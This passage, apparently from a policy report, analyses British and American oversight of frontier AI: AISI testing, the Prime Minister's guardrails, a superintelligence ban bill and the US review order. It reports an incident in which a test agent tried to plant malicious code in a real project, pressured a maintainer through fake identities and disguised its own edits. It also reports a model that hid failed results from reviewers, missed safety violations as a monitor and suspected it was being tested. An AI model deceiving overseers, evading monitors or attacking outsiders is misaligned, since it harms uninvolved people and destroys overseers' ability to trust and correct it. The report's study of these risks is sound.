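Even pure measurement requires choosing what to measure. In 2024 AISI explained that it tested the abilities that "would cause us most concern", a choice that rests on a value judgement.

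The government has publicly changed that choice once. The institute's founding paper of 2023 put both safety and security within its scope. According to a note on AISI's *Fourth progress report*, the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The government announced that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute gained a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office, and has since published work on fraud and on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

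The change was narrower than the new name suggests. The institute still studies both the risk that people lose control of AI and some effects on ordinary users. In one of its surveys, a third of 2,028 British participants had used AI for emotional support or company in the past year, and 4% did so every day. But AISI limits this work to effects closely tied to what models can do, and leaves aside "more diffuse economic or environmental effects". It has run a pilot study on productivity at work, but job losses and unfair hiring software are not among its main subjects.

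These priorities are defensible because the institute has a small expert staff, other public bodies deal with discrimination, and a biological attack could kill a great many people. But being turned down for a job by a biased system is also a real harm, and probably a much more common one. Ministers decided for the institute that rare catastrophes should come before such injustices, which is a moral judgement.

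The comparison group's success rate matters just as much. AISI asked people without scientific training to write instructions for recovering a virus, a step in laboratory work with viruses. Those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of producing workable instructions as those with only the internet (the margin of error ran from 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If one person in five would have succeeded with the internet alone, their odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives about 1.18, a success rate of 54%. If only one in a hundred would have succeeded, the same multiplier raises the rate to about 4.5%, so the danger to the public is quite different.

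Comparing a new model with the internet is also a demanding test, because it counts all the help that earlier models already gave, which a comparison with the company's last model would leave out. In AISI's research on politics, the internet comparison instead made the chatbot look harmless, because talking to it improved people's political knowledge by almost exactly as much as searching the web did. AISI adds that other studies have found otherwise.

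The Trends Report does not name any model or company in its test results. AISI says it wants to show trends rather than rank developers. It also withholds the details of its most dangerous tasks to prevent misuse, which is hard to argue with. But leaving out the names deprives buyers of useful information. A hospital choosing a chatbot, for example, would surely want to know which companies' safeguards were bypassed with a method found online.

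AISI's separate posts name models, sometimes with results that reflect badly on the developer. In September 2026 AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. The suspicion that AISI protects companies because it needs their goodwill is therefore at most partly right. AISI credits their continued cooperation to tests that are "rigorous, reproducible and grounded in real‑world risk", but a body with a legal right of access would have less reason to be discreet.

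### The test that reached real people

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving its research systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They traced it to a routine hacking test of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 had tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It had researched the project's maintainers, then created fake identities to pressure one of them into approving the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI shut down the tests within an hour of the alert, and its investigation found no resulting harm.

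AISI had run this exercise 122 times with seven models. It found 19 actions outside the limits of the test, in ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5's rate of about one run in five may not hold elsewhere, because the runs influenced each other. One agent left public messages that offered to collaborate and explained how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left.

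The institute had created some of the conditions for this. It had given the agents open access to the internet and turned off the developers' filters against hacking, because it wanted to know what a capable attacker could do. Nobody was monitoring the runs as they happened. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because this had seemed unnecessary with models trained to behave well. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that the task had no legitimate solution. This mistake does not fully explain the behavior, because the agent also acted this way in some runs where it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended.

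AISI had weighed the risk of giving previous generations of models open internet access and found it acceptable. In the incident report, it admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". AISI was deciding how much risk to tolerate, which it otherwise leaves to ministers and companies. Realistic tests benefit everyone who relies on the results, but the risk fell on people such as the project's maintainer, who had never agreed to take part.

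The decision may have been sound when AISI made it. Weak agents were unlikely to attack anyone and could do little damage if they did. As agents improved, the same rule allowed more risk. AISI was unusually well placed to notice this because its own tests measured the improvement.

AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. With help from the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber-defence agency, it tightened control of internet access, began to monitor tests as they run, and reviewed how it designs them. By 1 October it could resume most of its testing, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

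Agents in these exercises used to get internet access by default, but under the new rule testers must justify it each time. AISI in effect faced the same choice that governments face over releases, and it chose the more cautious default. But an agent with restricted access may look less dangerous than it would be in the hands of a real attacker. The pause also left Britain without its most demanding hacking tests for about two months, while companies were launching new models.

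### Access without a right to it

The institute had not yet resumed those tests when it nearly lost early access to new models. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, the news site Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the institute until American agencies had tested them.

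Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official justified it to Politico by saying that "they're American companies" and that the policy covered every new frontier model. Neither company replied to Kelly's questions before publication. The Russian newspaper Kommersant, citing Politico in *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), reported that the companies had not objected and that Anthropic had limited AISI's access to another model, Claude Mythos 5.1. President Trump had said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models.

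The White House soon reversed its position. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give AISI early access, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days. American rules could still restrict sharing models abroad in future.

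Seventeen days is a short time, but access before a launch is far more useful than access after it. Once a model is public, AISI can still test it and warn people, but its findings can no longer delay the release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute can't count on keeping its privileged access and should develop other strengths. They suggest that it help British testing companies grow, and act as an honest broker on technical questions because it belongs to neither AI superpower. Both ideas are sensible, but ministers couldn't use either to find out what an unreleased model can do.

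The obvious remedy is a law, and eWeek reported in August that Narayan defended the voluntary system but did not rule one out. One practical difficulty, according to the article, is that a law would have to specify whether it covered only the underlying model or also the agents that companies build from it, with their tools, passwords and access to networks. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee included the lack of legal powers to obtain models among its ten gaps. It pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that a company will share a model before release, or that anyone will act when the company and the institute disagree about the model's safety.

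The government has so far resisted calls for a law requiring independent tests. The Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected them in early December, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). He pointed out that frontier development is concentrated in the United States and China, and warned that Britain could lose access to overseas technology if it legislated alone.

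The worry is reasonable, because a company that had to wait for a British test might launch in Britain last, or not at all, and British businesses and patients would suffer. American companies still sell in the European Union, which already imposes duties on the developers of the largest models, but its market is several times larger than Britain's. How serious the worry is depends on how one weighs a late or missed product against a harmful one. Reynolds's position implies that, for now, the loss of access is the greater danger.

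September's events support both sides. A British law could not have overruled the White House, but it could have made the companies choose between sharing a model with AISI and postponing its British launch. They might then have argued with Washington instead of quietly complying. If Washington had held firm, however, Britain would have been left without the models.

A duty to test would also do little by itself. The committee listed the lack of power to restrict or halt a release as a separate gap. If AISI had a legal right to access every model but ministers had neither a threshold nor the power to enforce one, a company could hand over its model, receive an alarming result and still release it on schedule.

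## The British institute's advice to the Prime Minister

In autumn 2026 AISI began telling companies and ministers its concerns as well as its test results. The change followed a promise by Andy Burnham, who had become Prime Minister in July. At the United Nations on 22 September, he committed Britain to work towards standards for developing the most capable AI securely and with appropriate transparency. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also planned to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to negotiate a global agreement on AI, with Britain as an honest broker.

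### The October paper

On 12 October AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* as part of its work on that promise. It argued that rapid progress had outpaced several practices companies use to manage risk and oversee their models, and that risks now arise earlier, during a model's development.

The second point is a problem for any system that ties its checks to a model's release. A company may use a new model internally for months, to write code and run experiments, before an outside tester sees it. If the model damages the company's systems or gets out onto the internet during that time, testing it shortly before launch or delaying the launch would come too late.

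The paper focuses on technical practices and controls for the development stage, and on how AISI wants to work with developers to establish them. AISI drew on three years of testing and on its partnership with its American counterpart, CAISSI. It stressed that it wanted to contribute to an industry-wide effort, not to impose requirements.

Good practice can put pressure on companies even when no law requires it. Once a state body has described it, a large customer can write it into a contract, and a court can ask why a company fell short of it. AISI also expects the work to inform formal technical standards later. By choosing which controls are most urgent, AISI is therefore already giving a kind of advice, and that choice depends partly on which harms it thinks are worst.

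### What the directors told the Prime Minister

On 29 November, the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, gave a stronger warning in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Burnham asked them to publish it, and it appeared the next afternoon, while he gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the Prime Minister.

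Part of the letter presents evidence about AI companies' growing use of AI to build their next models. The directors wrote that the prospect of this happening without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months" (*Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, The Straits Times, 2026). People in the field call this recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps to build a better one, which then does the same. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures behind the claim. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares.

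OpenAI's figure measures how heavily it uses its agents, which is only indirect evidence of how much research they get done. Anthropic's is more direct evidence, and it has risen remarkably fast. Two more doublings would take it past 100%. But a person may still choose the question and check the answer in work that AI leads, so even a high share would not mean that humans were no longer involved.

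De Zoete and Burnikell also wrote that present safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems. They knew of no method that ensures a model "consistently acts as its developers intend".

Faisal also reports results from AISI's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The model hid failed results from reviewers. When it reviewed transcripts containing known safety violations, it missed the violations in 19% of them, and in 51% when it could also see the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. It may have missed more with the chain of thought because the reasoning contained innocent-sounding explanations that it accepted.

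In 85% of runs, the model suspected it was being tested. This weakens any reassuring result, because a model may behave better when it suspects a test than in ordinary use.

The directors drew a conclusion from this evidence that goes well beyond it. They called themselves "highly uncertain" but believed that if development stayed "on the current course", AI's abilities could outgrow people's capacity to control it, with potentially serious harm. They reasoned that AI systems could take over more of AI development and speed it up while "the ability to monitor those systems weakens".

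That is plausible, but no test has shown that it will happen. The same AI systems could also speed up safety research, and nobody knows which effect will be larger. The directors were right to mark this as a judgement.

The passages that Burnham read out or the press quoted gave no probability for it. In September Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had put the chance that AI could threaten human survival within ten years above 10%, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

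Without a number, readers have to decide for themselves how likely "could" means. Someone who reads it as a 5% chance should favour slowing AI down if losing control would be more than 19 times as bad as a needless slowdown (0.95/0.05 = 19). At a 30% chance, losing control only has to be a little over twice as bad. Most people would probably say it is far more than 19 times as bad, so on these assumptions even a 5% chance supports slowing down.

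But the calculation holds only if slowing down removes the danger, and most leading developers are American or Chinese. If Britain acted alone and removed only a twentieth of the danger, the ratio at a 5% chance would have to exceed 380. A minister could agree with the whole letter and still conclude that a limit in Britain alone would achieve little.

Neither Faisal nor The Straits Times reports that the directors recommended setting a threshold, passing a law or delaying any model. The phrase "on the current course" implies that a different course would be safer, but it was up to Burnham to choose one.

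### From the letter to four guardrails

Burnham made his choice the same day. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he called for urgent international agreement on the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", and on four guardrails. He wants the G20 to adopt them in 2027 as a "Manchester Compact". None of the four yet contains a threshold or a deployment limit:

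| Guardrail | What it would need before it could stop a release |
|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and they can notice when it goes wrong and intervene | A required level of reliability, and a rule for models that fall short |
| Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly | A duty to disclose before launch, and a rule about which disclosures should delay it |
| Independent experts can check how developers manage risks | A right of access, and a consequence when the experts are not satisfied |
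| AI serves good ends such as science and medicine, and bad actors cannot get hold of it | A definition of the harms or uses that are unacceptable |

The first guardrail comes closest to a red line, but it is hard to reconcile with the letter. If no known method ensures that a model consistently acts as intended, no current model fully meets the guardrail. A government that took it literally would have to restrict products that millions of people already use. Burnham plainly doesn't intend that, so somebody will have to decide how much unreliability is acceptable for each use, since misreading one instruction in a thousand may be a nuisance in a word processor but intolerable in a power station.

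In the same announcement, the government promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require providers of essential services such as health, energy and water to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Companies that fail to meet its requirements would face tougher fines. The announcement is less precise about AI developers, who are to be "quick" to report incidents.

Twelve days earlier, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had published its list of ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. Burnham's guardrails touch on several of them, including independent verification and incident reporting. The first also relates to the committee's concern about how companies train models and use them internally before release. But the guardrails neither define acceptable risk nor provide a power to restrict or halt deployment, the two gaps that matter most for a decision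 to hold back a model.

Burnham announced two further steps that could fill these gaps. He will chair a cabinet committee on AI, which could set a threshold, though its stated purpose is broader: to gain the benefits of AI while managing it safely. AISI is also due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. A threshold is most likely to appear in these standards. If it does, AISI will have proposed the kind of limit it has so far left to others, and governments will have to decide whether they share the value judgement behind it.

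For now, cooperation remains voluntary. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and responsible, and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. He also offered AISI's expertise to other governments. The Budget had already put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, building AI-powered cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

### Waiting for the G20

The government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Labour once planned to move sooner. Its 2024 election manifesto, quoted in Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In office, the party agreed that AI needed its own legislation and said it would consult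 on binding rules and give the institute a basis in law, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. Ritchie argues that the manifesto promise rested largely on AI abilities that were then hypothetical but now exist.

There is a good case for going to the G20 first, because an agreement that covered American and Chinese developers would reduce the danger far more than a British law could, and would not put British users at a disadvantage. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thinks Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on guardrails against loss of control, but only if it gets the United States and China to join.

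That will be difficult, because a White House official said in September that Washington would press G20 members not to set up new bodies to oversee AI (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). A new inspectorate probably would not survive that objection, but shared standards might, because existing institutes could test against them.

Timing is also a problem, because G20 leaders will not meet under Britain's presidency until November 2027, and Burnham acknowledged to MPs that the world could not wait that long. The reported share of Anthropic's research led by AI rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, and the wait for the summit is almost twice that long. Putting the agreement first means accepting whatever risk builds up in the meantime. That might be the best choice available, but it is a decision about acceptable risk, and the government has not presented it as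 one.

### The proposal to ban superintelligence

Some members of Parliament wanted a firmer limit. On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems" in Britain. Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human ability in almost all intellectual work. Sobel brought in his bill under the Ten Minute Rule, a procedure that gives backbenchers a few minutes to argue for a change in the law. Such bills seldom pass unless the government supports them.

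Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to back the bill and to use the G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. They came from several parties and included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Their letter, published by the campaign group ControlAI, called for "a coalition of the willing". A July opinion article in PoliticsHome, *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, had made the central argument that Britain must prepare for the possibility that even the creators of the most advanced systems cannot reliably control them.

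The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Ministers had explained their general policy earlier in the year. In a Lords debate in January, the minister Baroness Lloyd of Effra stressed what advanced AI could do for science, public services and economic growth (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). Narayan, the AI minister, wrote in April that regulators should deal with nearly all AI "at the point of use" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). On this view, a medical regulator would deal with AI in hospitals and a financial regulator with AI in banks, while AISI would supply evidence of the risks.

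Regulating AI where people use it suits most products because, for example, a bank's regulator understands lending better than a general AI regulator would. But this approach does little about the danger in the November letter, which arises while a company is building a model, before any hospital or bank uses it. If the directors are right about that danger, this reason for rejecting the bill is weaker than it was in April.

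A ban also has serious problems. Nobody can test a system for superintelligence before it exists, and testing it afterwards might be too late. An enforceable ban would therefore need an earlier threshold, perhaps a certain level of ability to do AI research without people, and supporters would have to justify losing the benefits of systems beyond it. A British ban would also leave most leading companies free to continue abroad, though it would still matter because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

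Sobel's supporters and the government could agree on all the evidence and still disagree about who must prove what. A ban would stop anyone from building superintelligence, however large the promised benefits, while the guardrails would let companies keep building more capable systems as governments negotiate the terms. In a Lords debate in June, a speaker quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, describing the government's approach to AI as "increasingly out of step with public attitudes" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Neither the letter to Burnham nor his guardrails mentions any polls, but this report discusses the relevant ones later.

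### Too close to the companies, or too alarmed

Some critics worry that AISI relies on the goodwill of the companies it tests, and even admirers such as Cavanaugh and Camilleri see this as a weakness. AISI depends on these companies for data as well as access to models. The figures in the November letter on AI doing AI research came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Burnham, too, asked the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind what governments should do, the day before the letter's date.

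In September the chair of a parliamentary science committee wrote to Narayan with concerns that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, had taken on a global lobbying role. In the letter, which is on the UK Parliament website, the chair also asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient.

Three days later a committee of MPs complained to de Zoete, in a letter also published on the UK Parliament website, that AISI had taken almost two months to answer a meeting request and had then offered a date when Parliament was not sitting. A body that advises on national risks ought to make time for the people who hold the government to account, though a scheduling failure is not evidence that industry has captured it.

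The letter is the best evidence against the charge that AISI is too close to the companies. An institute that wanted to please OpenAI would be unlikely to tell the Prime Minister that the company's model hid failed results. But alarm can also benefit large companies if it leads to rules that they can afford to follow and smaller rivals cannot. SCL reported that a House of Lords committee had warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture. The December standards will be a better test of AISI's independence than anything it has written so far. The critics' charge will have some merit if the standards include only what the leading companies already do.

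In its report on large language models, the same Lords committee called "apocalyptic concerns about threats to human existence" exaggerated and wanted the government to focus more on nearer dangers, such as cyberattacks and child sexual exploitation, according to IT Pro's *The UK government’s AI goals are being stifled by ‘apocalyptic concerns’*. It feared that too much caution would make Britain miss out on some of the economic gains.

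That report dates from early 2024, before AI led any large share of the work at the leading companies. More immediate dangers have also grown since then. Burnham told MPs that November had seen more AI-assisted cyberattacks than the previous six months combined, and that AI appeared to have helped someone attack the Department for Work and Pensions. The advice in the letter to Burnham also does not depend on a risk of human extinction, since a model that evades its monitors could seriously damage a company or a hospital.

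But the Lords committee's complaint about priorities still has some merit. Ministers who spend time on loss of control have less time for other harms, and no test result can show what the right balance is. Critics can also fairly object to how the warning changed as it passed from scientists to politicians. The directors were "highly uncertain". Burnham read those words to MPs and told them that it was "not all doom", but his office's announcement left out "highly uncertain" and quoted him as saying that the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point".

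## The United States: review before release under unpublished criteria

In June 2026 the American government forced two leading models off the market, which no British minister has the power to do. By August it also had a written framework for reviewing the most capable models before release. But it has not published the framework, so the public cannot tell how much risk the government is willing to accept.

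### From testing agreements to an executive order

The American AI Safety Institute signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's technical standards agency. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes an apparent shift in federal policy from AI safety, such as aligning systems with human values, to AI security, such as protection against cyberattacks.

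On 5 May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their models before and after release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Developers may hand over versions with weaker safeguards or none, which show what a model could do for someone who got past its protections. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for a White House that had wanted rapid innovation without guardrails to beat China.

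Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had previewed in April, did much to bring about the change. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of software vulnerabilities. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that it could also work out how to exploit such flaws, which greatly shortens the time hackers need to launch an attack.

President Trump was due to sign an order on such models in May but postponed it. The draft would have given the government access to a model for up to 90 days before release, and some industry officials wanted to cut this to 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The version he signed on 2 June, Executive Order 14409, allows up to 30 days.

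CAISI became CAISSI that autumn, and its new name shares the term "Super Intelligence" with another executive order, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", which Trump signed on 29 September. NASA cites that order on its page *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024), which it has since revised.

### How the review works

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), concerns "covered frontier models", which it defines by a single ability, hacking. It gave the Departments of the Treasury, War and Homeland Security 60 days to build a classified set of tests for "advanced cyber capabilities" and decide what result makes a model "covered". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence agency, makes the final decision but must consult several other officials, including the National Cyber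 Director and the President's science adviser.

| Stage | What the order provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | The NSA Director decides whether a model is covered | The threshold, which is classified |
| Government access | Developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get the model | What the agencies must test in that time |
| Early release | Developers and the government choose the trusted partners together | Who qualifies, and how long this stage lasts |
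| A bad result | Nothing | Whether anyone may delay the release, and for how long |

Crossing the capability threshold in the first row only makes a model eligible for review. The order does not require extra safeguards for a covered model or forbid its release.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, not when the public does. These partners are meant to include organisations that protect critical infrastructure. Giving them early access is sensible, because a bank or power company that can use a powerful hacking model before criminals do has time to find and repair its own weaknesses.

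More details leaked in August. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. It excludes open models, which anyone can download. During the review, the models stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review. They encouraged companies to submit models that are almost ready for release.

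A nearly finished model is the best guide to what customers and attackers will get. But a review in the last month before release would come too late for the risks that arise during development, which AISI stressed in its October paper.

The order does not mention CAISI. The three departments must consult the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, among others, and BGR notes that the May draft did not give the Secretary that role. CAISI therefore contributes mainly through its own agreements with the companies. It can measure what a model does with its safeguards removed, but the order does not oblige the NSA to use the results. Like AISI, CAISI provides measurements while others decide what they mean for a release, but in the United States one official, the NSA Director, has the explicit job of applying a threshold.

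### Whether the government can stop a release

The order gives the government no power to stop a release. It rules out any reading that would authorise a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The law and policy forum Just Security argued that, to create such a requirement lawfully, the administration would have had to rely on an existing statute, which the order does not do, or get a new one from Congress.

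The government has nevertheless kept models from the public. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Fable 5, but it removed the models from public access altogether. According to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, the government then worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before they returned.

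The next case was OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which launched on 26 June to only a small group of partners. OpenAI said the government had requested this. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, and OpenAI released the model the next day, 13 days after the limited launch.

Export controls are an awkward tool for this purpose. They can apply when a foreigner gets access to controlled technology inside the United States, which officials treat as an export. An essay in the Harvard Law Review points out that a model's outputs do not exist until someone asks for them, and that the Commerce Department's export bureau has said potential access alone does not count. The government could in principle have listed the models themselves as controlled items, but in May 2025 the bureau had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for model weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

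It is also unclear what threshold Fable 5 had crossed. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision "entirely arbitrary" because it apparently followed Amazon's report of a jailbreak, not a formal test. A jailbreak alone can hardly justify withdrawing a model, since AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested by the end of 2025, and the same rule would have required withdrawing all of them. Presumably officials were worried about what Fable 5 could do once its safeguards were broken, but they had not told the public how much hacking ability would be too much.

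Commentators with quite different politics concluded that the United States now has a licensing system in all but name. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it a "de facto involuntary" system of approval. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argued that when OpenAI agreed to the government's request, it must have noticed what had happened to Anthropic. That is likely, though OpenAI might have cooperated anyway, as companies had done with government testers for nearly two years.

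The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but is concerned that nobody can check. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over its attempt to label the company a "supply chain risk", so the controls could have been a safety measure, a punishment or both. The government later limited a competitor's model too, OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which is some evidence that punishment was not the whole explanation. But OpenAI could start with a limited launch, while Anthropic lost models that were already on sale. A published threshold would have let outsiders judge whether the difference in treatment reflected a difference in risk.

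The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider giving the President a clear but temporary power to restrict a model. The government would have to disclose its use of the power, companies could challenge that use in court, and Congress might be able to overrule it. Such a power would fill the gap in the order, but Congress would still have to specify how dangerous a model must be before the President may act.

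### The case for secrecy

The order classifies the hacking tests, and the threshold for a covered model is also classified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order does not classify the framework, which contains the terms on which companies give the government access, but the White House chose not to publish it.

Officials have said little about why the criteria are unpublished. One told Axios that although some material was unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Forlini found it unclear whether the reason was national security, a wish to avoid outside experts' comments or something else.

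There are good reasons to keep the tests secret. A developer that knew the tasks could train its model to do badly on them and so escape review. Attackers could use the tasks as a list of techniques to try. AISI keeps the details of its own tests confidential for similar reasons, and few people in the field object.

The argument for hiding the threshold is weaker but still has some merit. A company that knew the threshold could adjust a model to score just below it. A foreign intelligence service might also learn which attacks most worry the NSA, and guess that American defences against them are poor.

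But the government could describe the threshold without revealing the tests. For example, it could say that it will review any model that would let a small criminal group without expert hackers break into a hospital's network. People could then argue about whether that threshold is too strict or too lax, and a developer still wouldn't know which tasks would be used to test its model. British nuclear regulators already publish the yearly risk of death they consider unacceptable while keeping the details of each plant's security secret.

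### The case for publication

On 9 September, 28 organisations from the left and the right asked Trump to release the framework, among them Public Citizen, the Center for American Progress and the conservative-leaning Americans for Prosperity. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accept that parts may need to stay secret. But they argue that the government has an "unequivocal duty" to disclose the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details, because the framework gives officials the power to deny or restrict the public's access to important technology.

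The signatories also object that only some companies know the rules. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, and on 4 August the White House went through the framework with invited companies, including Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. Forlini's sources said that various smaller companies also attended, but Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reported that the administration had generally excluded smaller and open-source developers from its discussions. Stan (2026) makes the same complaint in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*.

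Firms that have not seen the framework are probably at only a modest disadvantage for now. It excludes open models and seems unlikely to cover companies with less advanced systems, so many of these firms have nothing to submit. A small company whose next model might qualify could still be hurt, because it cannot plan for a month's wait or build the secure facilities the review requires if it doesn't know about them. A security firm that hopes to become a trusted partner faces a more immediate risk of losing customers to a rival that gets the best hacking model first.

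Secrecy also makes it hard for Congress to write a better law. In August a group of senators asked the administration for the standards it uses to decide whether a model is dangerous enough to restrict. Their request, the Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), sought an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. The senators argued that clear standards would strengthen national security, because companies would have more reason to build and use American models if they knew the rules.

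On 7 August the non-profit Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework's text, its legal basis and the names of the participants. It received no documents and sued in September. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) argues that the value of these records is "measured in weeks" because new models are already going through the review.

None of this had worked by mid-October. Democrats were still pressing the White House for answers on 6 October (Gold 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). A week later, Conner (2026, *The Many Open Questions*) confirmed that the administration had not released the framework, and it seems not to have been published since. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, lists several unanswered questions, including whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign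 governments. The answer mattered in practice to AISI, which had nearly lost its early access in September.

### An outside check on the NSA

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, has proposed a compromise that would keep the tests classified. In its *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argues that the order gives the NSA Director too many jobs. The Director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides whether a model meets it, so no qualified outsider can catch a mistake.

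Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, assess the evaluations. These centres have secure buildings, technical staff and experience with the agencies involved. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when they approve cloud services for federal use.

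Liu also proposes that NIST publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. These seem the easiest part of the process to make public, since an attacker would gain little from knowing that a partner must run a power grid or maintain widely used software. Published criteria would also make favouritism easier to spot. The Center for American Progress, for example, imagines a government that gives one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and denies it to the other.

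The outside assessors would be good at finding technical errors, such as a test that underestimates a model because the testers gave it poor tools. They would add some time and cost. They would be independent of the companies but not of the government, since federal agencies pay them. They could confirm that a model exceeded the NSA's threshold, but this would not show whether the threshold was set at the right level. The public would still need a description of the risk the NSA is willing to accept.

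### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence" safety. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the audits are to be both internal and external, and the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding.

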